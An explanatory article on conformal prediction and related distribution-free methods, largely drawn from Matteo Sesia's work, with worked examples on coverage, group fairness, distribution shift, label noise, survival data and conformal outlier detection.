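# What Matteo Sesia's distribution-free methods offer for trustworthy machine learning

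## What does a conformal prediction guarantee promise, and to whom?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that attaches an error guarantee to the output of a predictive model. It gives the user a prediction set, which is a list or range of answers rather than a single one, and the set contains the true answer at a rate the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. The model can be a linear regression, a random forest or a neural network that nobody can interpret. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any probability distribution of the data, as long as the data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable when shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but daily prices with an upward trend are not, because shuffling destroys the trend.

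Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik worked out conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates's *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory for decades before Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues popularised it in the United States. Matteo Sesia, who writes most of his papers with coauthors, builds on their work. He completed a doctorate in statistics at Stanford in 2020 under Emmanuel Candès and is now a tenured associate professor at the University of Southern California. His USC Marshall profile describes distribution-free and model-agnostic inference as a central theme of his research.

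### How split conformal prediction works

The easiest version to explain is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Divide the labelled data in two. Train the model on one part and keep the other part, the calibration set, away from it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the more unusual a data point looks to the model. For a model that predicts a quantity, a common choice is the distance between the prediction and the truth. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases.
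3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k = ceiling((1 − α)(n + 1)). Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, score each possible answer as if it were the true one, and keep every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff.

If a model forecasts a temperature of 20 degrees and the cutoff is 3, the prediction set runs from 17 to 23.

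The proof needs only a fact about ranks. If the true answer for the new case were known, it too would have a score, making n + 1 scores in all. The model saw none of these cases in training, and the cases are exchangeable, so their scores are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. The true answer lies in the prediction set exactly when the new score is among the k smallest, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may not.

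With n = 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the scores have no ties, the general bounds put coverage between 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because k needed no rounding. With one more calibration case, k rounds up to 91 and coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

A useful 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the formula sets the cutoff at the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the cutoff must be infinite and the prediction set must include every possible answer. This minimum starts to matter once one divides the data into groups.

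The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, which raise the cutoff and widen the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the sets can even be infinite. Two models can therefore both have a valid 90% guarantee while one of them is nearly useless, and comparing them requires looking at the size of their sets as well as their coverage.

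### A score for classifiers

Every score yields valid coverage on average, but the choice of score determines how large the sets are and in which cases they miss the true label. The older practice in classification was to keep each label whose estimated probability exceeded a fixed threshold. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected that one threshold then has to serve both easy and hard cases. With a threshold of 0.2, an image with one label at 0.97 gets a set containing that label, but an image with ten labels at 0.10 each gets an empty set, which is certain to miss the true label.

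Their score ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up the probabilities until it reaches the label in question. Suppose a classifier gives four labels the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. In the version without randomisation, the scores are the running totals 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. If calibration gives a cutoff of 0.82, the prediction set contains the first two labels. A less confident classifier would reach the cutoff after more labels, so harder cases get larger sets.

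The full method also subtracts a random fraction of each label's probability from its score. With the same cutoff, the third label in the example then enters the set about 13% of the time, and the set contains on average exactly 0.82 of the model's probability. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the randomised scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every case, easy or hard, so a single cutoff gives each case 90% coverage individually. If the probabilities are wrong, coverage may no longer be 90% for each case, but the average guarantee still holds as long as the data are exchangeable and the training algorithm ignores their order.

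Romano and colleagues tested how close the method comes to the ideal by measuring coverage in the worst slab, the slice of feature space where prediction sets missed most often. They searched 1,000 random directions for this slice, which had to hold at least a tenth of the cases. They located it on one part of the test data and measured coverage on the rest. They compared the method with the fixed-threshold method and with a method by Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi that applies quantile regression to the scores. All methods aimed for 90% coverage.

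In a simulation with ten features and ten classes, repeated 100 times with 1,000 training and 5,000 test samples, every method reached 90% coverage on average. In the worst slab, the new score stayed close to 90% with a support vector classifier and slightly below it with a random forest. The two other methods fell significantly short, even when given the true class probabilities. The new score also did better on two real datasets, measurements of protein expression in mice (500 training and 580 test samples per run) and MNIST images of handwritten digits (10,000 and 5,000).

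The one exception was a random forest on the digits, where all methods tended to undercover in the worst slab and the new score produced larger sets than the fixed threshold did. Romano and colleagues attribute this to poor probability estimates. Their explanation is plausible, and it shows the limit of the approach. Individual coverage is only as good as the classifier's probabilities, and the theorem does not guarantee that those are accurate.

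Splitting the data also means that the model trains on only part of it. The same paper adapts two methods, cross-validation+ and the jackknife+, that rotate the data through training and calibration, and these often gave smaller sets. However, the provable coverage drops to roughly 1 − 2α, or 80% when the user asks for 90%, although actual coverage in the experiments typically stayed at 90% or above.

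### What the average hides

The guarantee proved above is for marginal coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis 97.5% of the time for 80% of its patients, and 60% of the time for the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. But the error rate for the smaller group is 40%, sixteen times the 2.5% rate for the other patients.

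The guarantee is therefore a promise to the hospital, which sees many patients and can count its errors over all of them, and not to any particular patient. A patient who knows that she belongs to the smaller group can't rely on the 90%. *Elements of Conformal Prediction for Statisticians* (Sesia and Favaro, 2026) describes the field's guarantees as exact in finite samples but "typically of a marginal nature that requires careful interpretation." Even for the hospital, the 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the hospital has only one.

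The patient would want conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage among cases with exactly her features. A trivial method achieves this by returning every possible diagnosis with probability 90% and none with probability 10%, but its output gives her no information about her diagnosis. When features vary continuously, no method that works for every distribution can do essentially better. Vovk gave a version of this impossibility theorem in 2012. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines conditional guarantees and the obstacles to achieving them.

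The reason is that a sample cannot rule out an exception in a region it doesn't cover. Suppose a method achieves 90% conditional coverage for every distribution, and it is given 1,000 data points. Consider a region of feature space around one patient, so small that a random case falls in it with probability one in a million. Suppose a second world is identical to the first, except that the true answer within this region is always some absurd value. With probability of about 99.9%, none of the 1,000 data points falls in the region, and the two worlds then produce the same data. In the second world, the method must include the absurd value in this patient's set at least 90% of the time. Because the data differ between the two worlds less than 0.1% of the time, the method must include that value at least 89.9% of the time in the first world too. The same argument applies to every possible answer,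 so when the answers are real numbers, the expected length of the set is infinite.

The argument fails if features take only a few values, because the calibration set will then contain other cases with the same features as the new one. It also fails under some assumptions about the distribution, for instance that similar patients have similar diagnoses in some precise sense. Without either condition, a guarantee can be stronger than an average over all cases but weaker than a guarantee for each individual.

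### Coverage for groups

A crude remedy is to ask for more coverage than one needs. If prediction sets miss 1% of all cases, they miss at most 10% of the cases in any group that makes up a tenth of the population, even if every miss is in that group. But everyone then gets the larger sets that 99% coverage requires.

Romano, Barber, Sabatti and Candès proposed a more targeted guarantee, equalized coverage, in 2020. It requires choosing the groups in advance and calibrating separately within each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so women and men, for example, each get 90% coverage. Groups can also be defined by the true label instead of a feature. Scoring a candidate diagnosis of stroke only against calibration patients who had a stroke ensures that 90% of stroke patients have "stroke" in their set. Even with equal coverage, predictions can be less useful for one group. If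 the model is worse at diagnosing women, their sets will be larger, which at least lets the doctor see the weakness.

Equalizing coverage across several attributes at once is difficult because the number of combinations multiplies, leaving less calibration data for each. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) introduces Adaptively Fair Conformal Prediction (AFCP), which searches for the attribute along which the model fails worst and equalizes coverage for that attribute rather than for every combination.

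For a new patient, AFCP tries each possible diagnosis in turn as a placeholder for the unknown true one and adds the patient, with that label, to the calibration set. It then builds a prediction set for each of the n + 1 cases from the others and records the misses. For each attribute on a list supplied by the user, it computes the miss rate in the worst-off group. If the highest of these rates is significantly above α by a one-sided t-test, AFCP selects the attribute with that rate. Otherwise it selects none. AFCP's final selection for the patient includes an attribute only if every placeholder diagnosis led to its selection.

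The final prediction set is the union of the ordinary marginal set and a set for each placeholder, calibrated only on patients who share the new patient's value of the attribute that placeholder led to. In practice, when the sample is large, the placeholders nearly always lead to the same attribute because one patient has little influence on the miss rates. The union is then not much larger than the individual sets.

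The proof would fail without the placeholders. Choosing a group by looking at the calibration data, and then calibrating on those same data, treats the calibration cases differently from the new one, which breaks the symmetry the rank argument relies on. But one of the placeholders is the true diagnosis, and with that placeholder AFCP treats the new patient like everyone else when it chooses the group. Zhou and Sesia prove that, for exchangeable data, coverage is at least 1 − α among people who share the patient's value of the selected attribute. This result holds even if the t-test is rough. If AFCP selects no attribute, the guarantee is only marginal coverage.

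Their main simulation imitates a diagnosis task with six possible conditions and three patient attributes: age group (five values), region (four) and a fictional colour (Blue or Grey). Blue patients make up 10% of the population, and the simulation makes their diagnoses harder to predict. The total sample size ranges from 200 to 2,000, with half of each sample used for calibration. The target coverage is 90%, and the results are averages over 500 test points and 100 repetitions.

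Ordinary marginal sets were the smallest but significantly undercovered the Blue group. Calibrating separately in every combination of attributes gave the highest coverage, but the sets were too large to be informative, especially for Blue patients. Even the largest sample has only about 100 Blue patients in its calibration half, or about five in each of the 20 combinations of age and region. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine, so a typical Blue patient's set has to list all six conditions. AFCP can calibrate on all 100 together. It reached valid coverage for the Blue group with sets not much larger on average than the marginal ones, and as the sample grew, it came to select colour consistently as the attribute to protect.

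At the smallest sample sizes, AFCP slightly undercovered the Blue group. With so little data, the t-test often found no significant bias, so AFCP selected no attribute. This is consistent with the theorem, which protects the attribute that the method selects. A variant that always selects one attribute did slightly better at these sizes, and Zhou and Sesia recommend it when there is prior reason to suspect that a group is badly served.

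The results were similar on the Nursery data set, which has 12,960 applications to nursery schools that a classifier sorts into ranks. The five attributes that could be protected form 216 combinations. Even the largest sample, 5,000 applications with half used for calibration, had fewer than 12 calibration cases per combination on average. AFCP again gave valid coverage for the hardest group, with smaller prediction sets than the methods that protect every attribute. The computation is manageable, if not trivial. One experiment with 1,000 calibration and 500 test samples took under 25 minutes on a single processor.

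These results are encouraging, but the researchers introduced the bias themselves in both experiments. In the Nursery data, they added noise to the labels for one parental occupation and cut that group to a tenth of its size. AFCP is designed for this situation, where there is a single strong bias along a listed attribute. Zhou and Sesia acknowledge that it does not always find the most relevant attribute, particularly in small samples. A group that no recorded attribute identifies, such as patients with an undocumented condition, gets no protection beyond the average guarantee.

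John Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* continues this research on conditional coverage. It analyses a method that fits a quantile regression to held-out data, replacing the single cutoff with one that can vary with the features, and seeks approximate coverage within groups of interest. Conformal methods can therefore offer more than the marginal guarantee. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists the opposite belief among the common misconceptions and attributes it to equating the whole field with its simplest method. The theorem still applies, however, and the July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* names the lack of guaranteed coverage for every input or class as one of the two principal caveats about conformal prediction, the other being the assumption of exchangeability.

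## What happens when the calibration data do not match future cases?

The proof of coverage assumes that the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the calibration data and the cases the model is used on come from different populations. If new cases tend to be harder than the calibration cases, their scores fall in the top ranks too often, and more than a fraction α of them exceed the cutoff.

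Suppose the hospital in the earlier example opens a specialist clinic, and the harder group, which has 60% coverage, grows from 20% of patients to 50%. Coverage within each group stays the same, but average coverage falls from 90% to 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.75%. The method gives no warning, because it computes the cutoff from old cases and never receives the true diagnoses of new ones. Equalized coverage for the two groups would have prevented this drop, because it does not depend on each group's share of patients.

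### Two general repairs

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas proposed weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but the relation between features and answers does not. The method weights each calibration score by how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. In the hospital, patients in the harder group get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The cutoff is the score at which the running total, starting from the lowest score, reaches 90% of all the weight. The new patient's own weight is included and counted as lying above every calibration score. With the right weights, average coverage is again at least 90%.

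The user must know the ratio of new to old frequencies for every combination of features. Counting is enough when there are two groups, but for images or long medical records the user has to estimate the ratio, and the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Estimating it requires the features of new patients but not their diagnoses. Reweighting cannot make up for cases that the calibration set lacks. If a patient's features were very rare in the old data, her own weight can exceed 10% of the total, and her prediction set must then include every possible answer.

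In a 2023 paper led by Barber, the same four statisticians bounded how much coverage a method can lose under any kind of shift. In the simplest bound of this type, the loss is at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. In the hospital, the harder group's share rose from 0.2 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.3 and coverage must be at least 60%. Actual coverage was 79%. The 2023 result also allows the user to fix weights in advance, for instance to favour recent cases, and bounds the loss by a weighted average of such distances. It requires no model of the shift, but the user can calculate the bound only with a limit on the distances, and data on new cases without their answers can't provide that limit.

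### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Calibration labels may be wrong even when the features match those of future cases. Crowd workers make mistakes labelling images, and organisations sometimes add random errors on purpose to protect privacy. The user wants to predict true labels but has to calibrate on noisy ones. In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) worked out how this affects coverage. Let C(t) be the probability that a case's true label has a score of at most t, and N(t) the same probability for its noisy label. To target 90% coverage, standard calibration chooses a cutoff t at which N(t) is about 90%. True coverage is therefore about 90% plus the difference C(t) − N(t), which they call the coverage inflation factor.

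This difference is usually positive. If a worker labels a picture of a deer as a truck, a good classifier gives "truck" a high nonconformity score, which raises the cutoff and makes every prediction set larger. On average, the sets are never too small if the errors depend only on the true label, not the image, and the model tends to score the true label lower than the wrong ones. Collecting more noisy data does not shrink the sets. The difference can also be negative, for example when workers and the classifier both mistake huskies for wolves. The wrong labels then get low scores, which lowers the cutoff, and the sets miss too many huskies.

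The correction estimates C from the noisy data. It is easiest to follow when a label is replaced, with probability ε, by one drawn at random from all K labels. Then

N(t) = (1 − ε) C(t) + ε R(t),

where R(t) is the probability that a randomly drawn label scores at most t. This is simply the average size of the prediction sets at cutoff t divided by K, so one can compute it without any labels. Suppose there are ten labels, ε is 0.051, and the sets at the standard cutoff contain 1.5 labels on average. Then R is 0.15 and C = (0.90 − 0.051 × 0.15)/0.949, or about 94%. The cutoff can come down until the estimate of C is 90% plus a safety margin for estimation error. For more complicated noise, the method needs a matrix with the probability of each recorded label given each true one, and inverts it to recover C.

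Sesia, Wang and Tong mainly sought 90% coverage separately for each true label, which requires many examples of even the rarest one. In *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage* (2025), Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues, including Sesia, aimed for the average guarantee instead. Their margin shrinks as the whole calibration set grows. For the random replacement above, it is at most √(π/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases. That is 4 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.3 with 10,000. In a small sample the margin can cancel the gain, so both papers recommend an "optimistic" variant that uses the standard cutoff whenever it is lower. This variant remains valid if label noise makes the standard sets sufficiently conservative.

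The finite-sample guarantee assumes that errors depend only on the true label and that the user knows their probabilities. Both assumptions hold when an organisation adds the noise itself. Otherwise someone has to estimate the probabilities, for example from a small set of cases with both clean and noisy labels. One could calibrate directly on the clean labels, but estimating one or two noise parameters takes fewer of them than calibrating a cutoff for every label. Sesia and colleagues also prove coverage when the user has only a confidence region for the noise parameters, but the resulting sets are larger. Using the best estimate instead has less theoretical support, but it gave smaller sets and valid coverage in their simulations.

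Both papers tested the correction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by about 50 crowd workers. The researchers drew one worker's label at random for each image, and it matched the true label about 95.4% of the time. With 500 to 9,500 calibration images, the standard sets covered more than the 90% requested. The corrected sets had valid coverage and were smaller, by a margin that grew with the calibration sample. The workers' errors may not follow the random-replacement model that the method assumed, so this is some evidence that a rough noise model is good enough.

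Bortolotti and colleagues also used BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images with an older, noisier set of labels and a corrected one. They grouped the land types into six classes, the rarest making up about 0.1% of the images. Correcting for noise again removed the excess coverage once the calibration set was large enough, but the practical gain was small because both standard and corrected prediction sets averaged roughly 1.3 labels. The version with a guarantee for each label produced much larger sets, particularly in small samples. The researchers estimated the noise from training images with both kinds of label. They suggest, but did not test, that such an estimate could be used for other satellite collections with a similar labelling process and no clean labels.

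Complicated label noise remains difficult to correct for. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which develops a related correction for uniform noise, concludes that none of the finite-sample margins it compares is effective for a general noise matrix. Bortolotti and colleagues offer a tighter margin based on a large-sample approximation. It did better in their simulations when the noise was far from uniform, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. Another option is to clean the labels before calibrating. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the error rate in the same CIFAR-10H labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%. The cleaned labels gave smaller prediction sets than the noisy ones, with coverage still above 90%.

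### Labels that nobody has seen before

Coverage can fail even when the data are exchangeable and every label is correct. Standard conformal classification assumes a complete list of possible labels. A face recognition system has no such list, because the next photograph may show a stranger, whose name cannot be in the prediction set.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) quantifies how labels absent from the data can reduce coverage. Let p be the probability that the next case has such a label. Theorem 1 shows that if a standard method uses only the labels seen so far, its coverage is at least 1 − α − p and at most 1 − p. If there are no ties, its coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

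Their example uses the Dirichlet process, a model in which new labels never stop appearing. After n cases, the next label is new with probability θ/(θ + n), where θ controls how often new labels arise. With θ = 100 and n = 100, this probability is one half, so a method that aims for 90% coverage achieves at most 50%. Even after 900 cases, one label in ten would be new, so the method could reach 90% coverage only if it made no errors on the labels it had already seen.

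Xie and colleagues, including Sesia, add a "joker" symbol to the prediction set that stands for all unseen labels. Adding it to every set would be safe but uninformative, so they test whether the new case could have an unseen label and leave the joker out if the evidence against an unseen label is strong enough.

The test uses an idea named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing: the number of species seen exactly once indicates how likely the next observation is to be a new species. Suppose a system has 999 photographs, and 49 people appear in exactly one photograph each. If the next photograph shows a stranger, 50 of the 1,000 photographs will show someone who appears only once. Because the order of the photographs is arbitrary, the probability that the last one is among those 50 is 50/1,000, or 5%. This is the conformal Good–Turing p-value, (M + 1)/(n + 1), where n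 is the number of existing photographs and M is the number of labels (here, people) seen exactly once. A small value is evidence that the next label is not new.

This version gives every new photograph the same p-value. A sharper version uses the features to score each photograph, with higher scores for those that more closely resemble photographs of people who appear often. If only four of the 49 single photographs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value falls to 5/1,000. If the method omits the joker whenever the p-value is at most 2%, strangers for whom it wrongly omits the joker will make up at most 2% of all cases.

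The full method divides the error allowance among this test, the ordinary prediction set and a second test, which can discard all the known labels if the case is clearly new. A 10% allowance might be split into 2%, 7% and 1%. Coverage of at least 90% holds in finite samples if the user fixes the split in advance. Xie and colleagues choose the split by cross-validation, which could in theory invalidate the guarantee. They also put the rarest labels in the training set, where those labels are most useful, and use weights to correct for the uneven division. They can compute these weights from their own rule for dividing the data, unlike a hospital facing an unknown shift, although in practice the rule uses an estimated share of rare labels.

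In simulations with 2,000 cases, the standard method's coverage fell further below 90% as θ rose from 0 to 1,000 and new labels became more common. At θ = 1,000, a third of new cases have an unseen label, so the standard method's coverage can't exceed 67%. The new method maintained 90% throughout. In tests on CelebA celebrity photographs, the researchers sampled 2,000 people and used between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled images, aiming for 80% coverage. With few images, only the standard method fell short of that target. Putting rare labels in the training set also made the prediction sets substantially smaller.

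A joker counts as a correct answer for any new label but doesn't identify that label, so coverage figures for this method are meaningful only alongside the frequency of jokers. In the simulations, the test that used features produced the fewest jokers. When new labels are impossible, the method tends to give larger sets than the standard one, because it uses part of its error allowance on unnecessary tests.

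### Outcomes that follow-up does not reach

In a clinical trial, some patients are still alive when the study ends, and others withdraw. Researchers know only that these patients survived at least until they were last observed, which is called censoring. Dropping them from the calibration set would bias it towards early deaths. Conformal methods for such data usually aim for a lower prediction bound, a time that the patient will outlive with, say, 90% probability.

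*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès and Lei, 2021) treats the easier case in which researchers know when each patient's follow-up would have ended, even for patients who died earlier, as in a trial with a fixed end date. The method picks a horizon, say 24 months, and keeps only patients with at least that much potential follow-up. Researchers know each of these patients' survival time capped at 24 months, and a lower bound on the capped time is also a lower bound on the full one. If the length of follow-up has nothing to do with the patients, coverage holds in finite samples. If it depends on their features, the patients who remain are a skewed sample. The method corrects this covariate shift with estimated weights, so coverage is only approximate.

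In most studies, researchers do not know how long they would have followed a patient who died. If she died in month 10, they can't tell whether she belongs among those with 24 months of potential follow-up. Sesia and Svetnik (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, fill this gap in four steps:

1. Train one model to predict survival and another to predict the length of follow-up.
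2. For each calibration patient who died, draw a random end of follow-up from the second model, restricted to times after her death.
3. Apply the earlier method to the completed data, with weights from the follow-up model.
4. Compare the resulting bound with the time that the survival model alone gives a 90% chance of outliving, and report the lower of the two.

The last step makes the method "doubly robust". The bound from step 3 is approximately valid if the follow-up model is accurate, and the survival model's own bound is approximately valid if the survival model is accurate. The lower of the two bounds is therefore approximately valid if either model is accurate, but not if both are wrong.

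This guarantee holds only in the limit, as the training and calibration samples grow and at least one model converges to the truth. Sesia and Svetnik consider exact finite-sample guarantees generally unachievable here without strong assumptions. They prove finite-sample bounds but call them "too loose to be practically useful on their own." Support for using the method on a real trial therefore comes largely from experiments. In simulated and real data, it performed about as well as an earlier method by Qi and colleagues when the survival model was good, and maintained coverage better when the model was poor.

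Other researchers have looked for firmer guarantees. *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov and colleagues, 2025) reports finite-sample guarantees under the same assumptions as the methods for known follow-up times. *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier bounds are limited because they hold only with high probability and up to a tolerance. It proposes a reweighting scheme with an exact guarantee under an assumption called strong ignorability.

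### What each repair assumes instead

| Repair | What it no longer requires | What it requires instead | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The same mix of features in old and new cases | An unchanged relation between features and answers, and the ratio of new to old frequencies | Finite-sample if the ratio is known, approximate if estimated |
| Bound on lost coverage | Exchangeable data | A limit on the distance between old and new data | Finite-sample, but below the target |
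| Noise correction | Correct calibration labels | Errors that depend only on the true label, with known probabilities | Finite-sample if the probabilities are known, or with a valid confidence region for them |
| Joker symbol | A complete list of labels | A split of the error allowance fixed in advance; the data must still be exchangeable | Finite-sample, but a joker does not identify the label |
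| Survival bound of Sesia and Svetnik | Complete outcomes | Survival and follow-up times that are independent among patients with the same features, and one accurate model | Large-sample only |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Experts can relabel a few hundred images to estimate how often crowd workers err, and a hospital can compare the features of its old and new patients. The hospital needs new diagnoses to check that the relation between features and diagnoses has stayed the same. The independence assumption in survival analysis is the hardest to verify, because nobody observes both the time of death and the end of follow-up for the same patient. If patients withdraw because they are getting sicker in ways their recorded features do not capture, the bounds may be too optimistic, however large the study is.

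## How far can a list of flagged outliers be trusted?

Prediction sets are useful only for cases from the calibration population, or from one that differs from it in a known way. Outlier detection tests whether a new case belongs to the calibration population. For example, a bank with records of legitimate card payments may want to know which of today's payments don't fit the pattern, so that its staff can investigate them. The legitimate payments are inliers, and payments from any other distribution are outliers.

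The bank trains a model on some of the legitimate payments so that more unusual payments get higher nonconformity scores. It keeps the other legitimate payments as a calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès, Sesia and colleagues, 2022) shows what the bank can then promise about the payments it flags.

### From scores to a list of flags

The conformal p-value of a new payment is

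p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

With n = 999 calibration payments, a new payment that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001. If exactly 49 of them score higher, its p-value is 0.05. If there are no ties, an inlier's p-value is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.002 or any other multiple of 0.001 up to 1, by the same rank argument that justifies prediction sets. An inlier therefore has a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less.

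A small p-value is evidence that the payment does not come from the calibration distribution, but not that it is harmful. The payment could be fraud or the first purchase of a honeymoon abroad. Ordinary payments will also get small p-values if spending habits have changed since calibration. Nor does a small p-value show that another model, such as one that predicts the customer's credit risk, is wrong about this case, because models can be right about unusual cases and wrong about ordinary ones.

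If the bank tests 1,000 payments and flags every p-value up to 0.05, it will flag about 50 legitimate ones, which is a poor result if there are only 20 frauds. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, published in 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of inliers among the flagged points. For m test points and a target FDR of α, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
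2. Compare the r-th smallest p-value with rα/m, for every r from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest r for which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and flag the r points with the smallest p-values. If there is no such r, flag nothing.

With 1,000 test payments and a 10% target, the limit is r × 0.0001. Suppose 30 test payments score above some cutoff and only two of the 999 calibration payments do. All 30 then have p-values of at most 0.003, which is the limit for r = 30, so the bank can flag them. Because the two groups are about the same size, we would expect about two legitimate test payments to exceed the cutoff as well. The procedure adds one for safety, giving an estimate of three false flags out of 30, or 10%.

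The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the limit reaches this value only at r = 10, so the bank's list will contain either no payments or at least ten. The flagged payments need not all have the smallest p-value. If five payments have a p-value of 0.001 and fifteen have 0.002, the bank can flag all 20, because the limit at r = 20 is 0.002. But the bank can't flag a single fraud on its own, however extreme its score. It would need 9,999 calibration payments to do that. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on an explicit model of the data may be more powerful when outliers are few but extreme, if the model is accurate.

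### What a shared calibration set does to the errors

All 1,000 p-values depend on the same 999 calibration scores. If few of those scores happen to be high, every new payment looks more unusual than it should, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration scores, the correlation between the p-values of two inliers is 1/(n + 2) when scores are continuous. That is only about 0.001 here, but 1,000 test points form almost half a million pairs.

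This is enough to invalidate Fisher's combination test, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers. Fisher's test adds up −2 log p over the m points in the batch. If all of them are inliers and their p-values are independent, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so an unusually large sum suggests that outliers are present. With a shared calibration set, the variance is about 1 + m/n times as large.

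Suppose there are three times as many test points (m) as calibration points (n). The sum's variance is then four times what the test assumes, so its standard deviation is twice as large. A 5% test rejects when the sum is 1.645 assumed standard deviations above its mean, which is only 0.82 actual standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that level 20.5% of the time, and this is the test's actual error rate in the large-sample limit. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the error rate is at least 71.7%. The remedy is to divide the sum's distance from its expected value, 2m, by √(1 + m/n) before applying the test.

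The BH procedure does not need this repair. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have a strong form of positive dependence, under which Benjamini and Yekutieli had already shown that BH controls the FDR. Roughly, when one inlier has a small p-value by chance, other points tend to have small p-values too. The list then gets longer, so one false flag makes up a smaller share of it. Fisher's test treats each small p-value as new evidence, so it counts the same accident many times.

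The FDR is at most α times the share of inliers among the test points. If 90% of the payments are legitimate, a 10% target gives an FDR of at most 9%. Storey's correction estimates the share of inliers from the number of large p-values and raises the target to make up the difference. Positive dependence can invalidate this correction in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it remains valid with conformal p-values.

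### The calibration set in hand

An FDR of 10% limits the average proportion of false flags, so more than 10% of the flags on today's list may be false. On a day without any outliers, every flag is false, and the guarantee means only that the list has at least a 90% chance of being empty. This chance is also an average over possible calibration sets. If a bank uses one calibration set all year and that set is unlucky, its lists may contain too many false flags every day.

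For a fixed p-value threshold α, the false positive rate is the share of all inliers that the threshold would flag, and it depends on which calibration set was drawn. Bates and colleagues use a known result to show that, across calibration sets of n points, this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 calibration points and a threshold of 10%, the distribution is Beta(10, 91), which has a mean of 9.9% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About one calibration set in 18 gives a false positive rate above 15%.

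More calibration data bring the actual false positive rate closer to the nominal rate α, but a lower α requires more data. With n calibration points, the relative spread of the actual rate is roughly 1/√(nα). With 1,600 points, the actual rate is very unlikely to exceed 12% when the nominal rate is 10%, but it can still exceed 1.5% when the nominal rate is 1%. The coverage of prediction sets varies across calibration sets in the same way.

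Bates and colleagues therefore propose p-values with calibration-conditional validity, meaning that they are valid at every threshold at once for a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, such as 90%. The correction works because the true false positive rates at the n possible cutoffs behave like n uniform random numbers sorted in increasing order, whatever the distribution of the data. The user chooses limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ so that, with probability 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most bᵢ for every i, and then replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. Given the calibration set, the corrected p-values of different test points are independent, so they can be used in any procedure that requires independence, including Fisher's test.

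Many sets of limits satisfy this condition, and the best ones for detecting outliers raise the small p-values least. With 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, a classical bound would add 0.039 to every p-value, which would make most lists empty. The limits that Bates and colleagues derive from a generalised Simes inequality raise the smallest p-value from 0.001 to only 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Even so, with 1,000 test points and a 10% target, the shortest possible non-empty list grows from ten points to 46.

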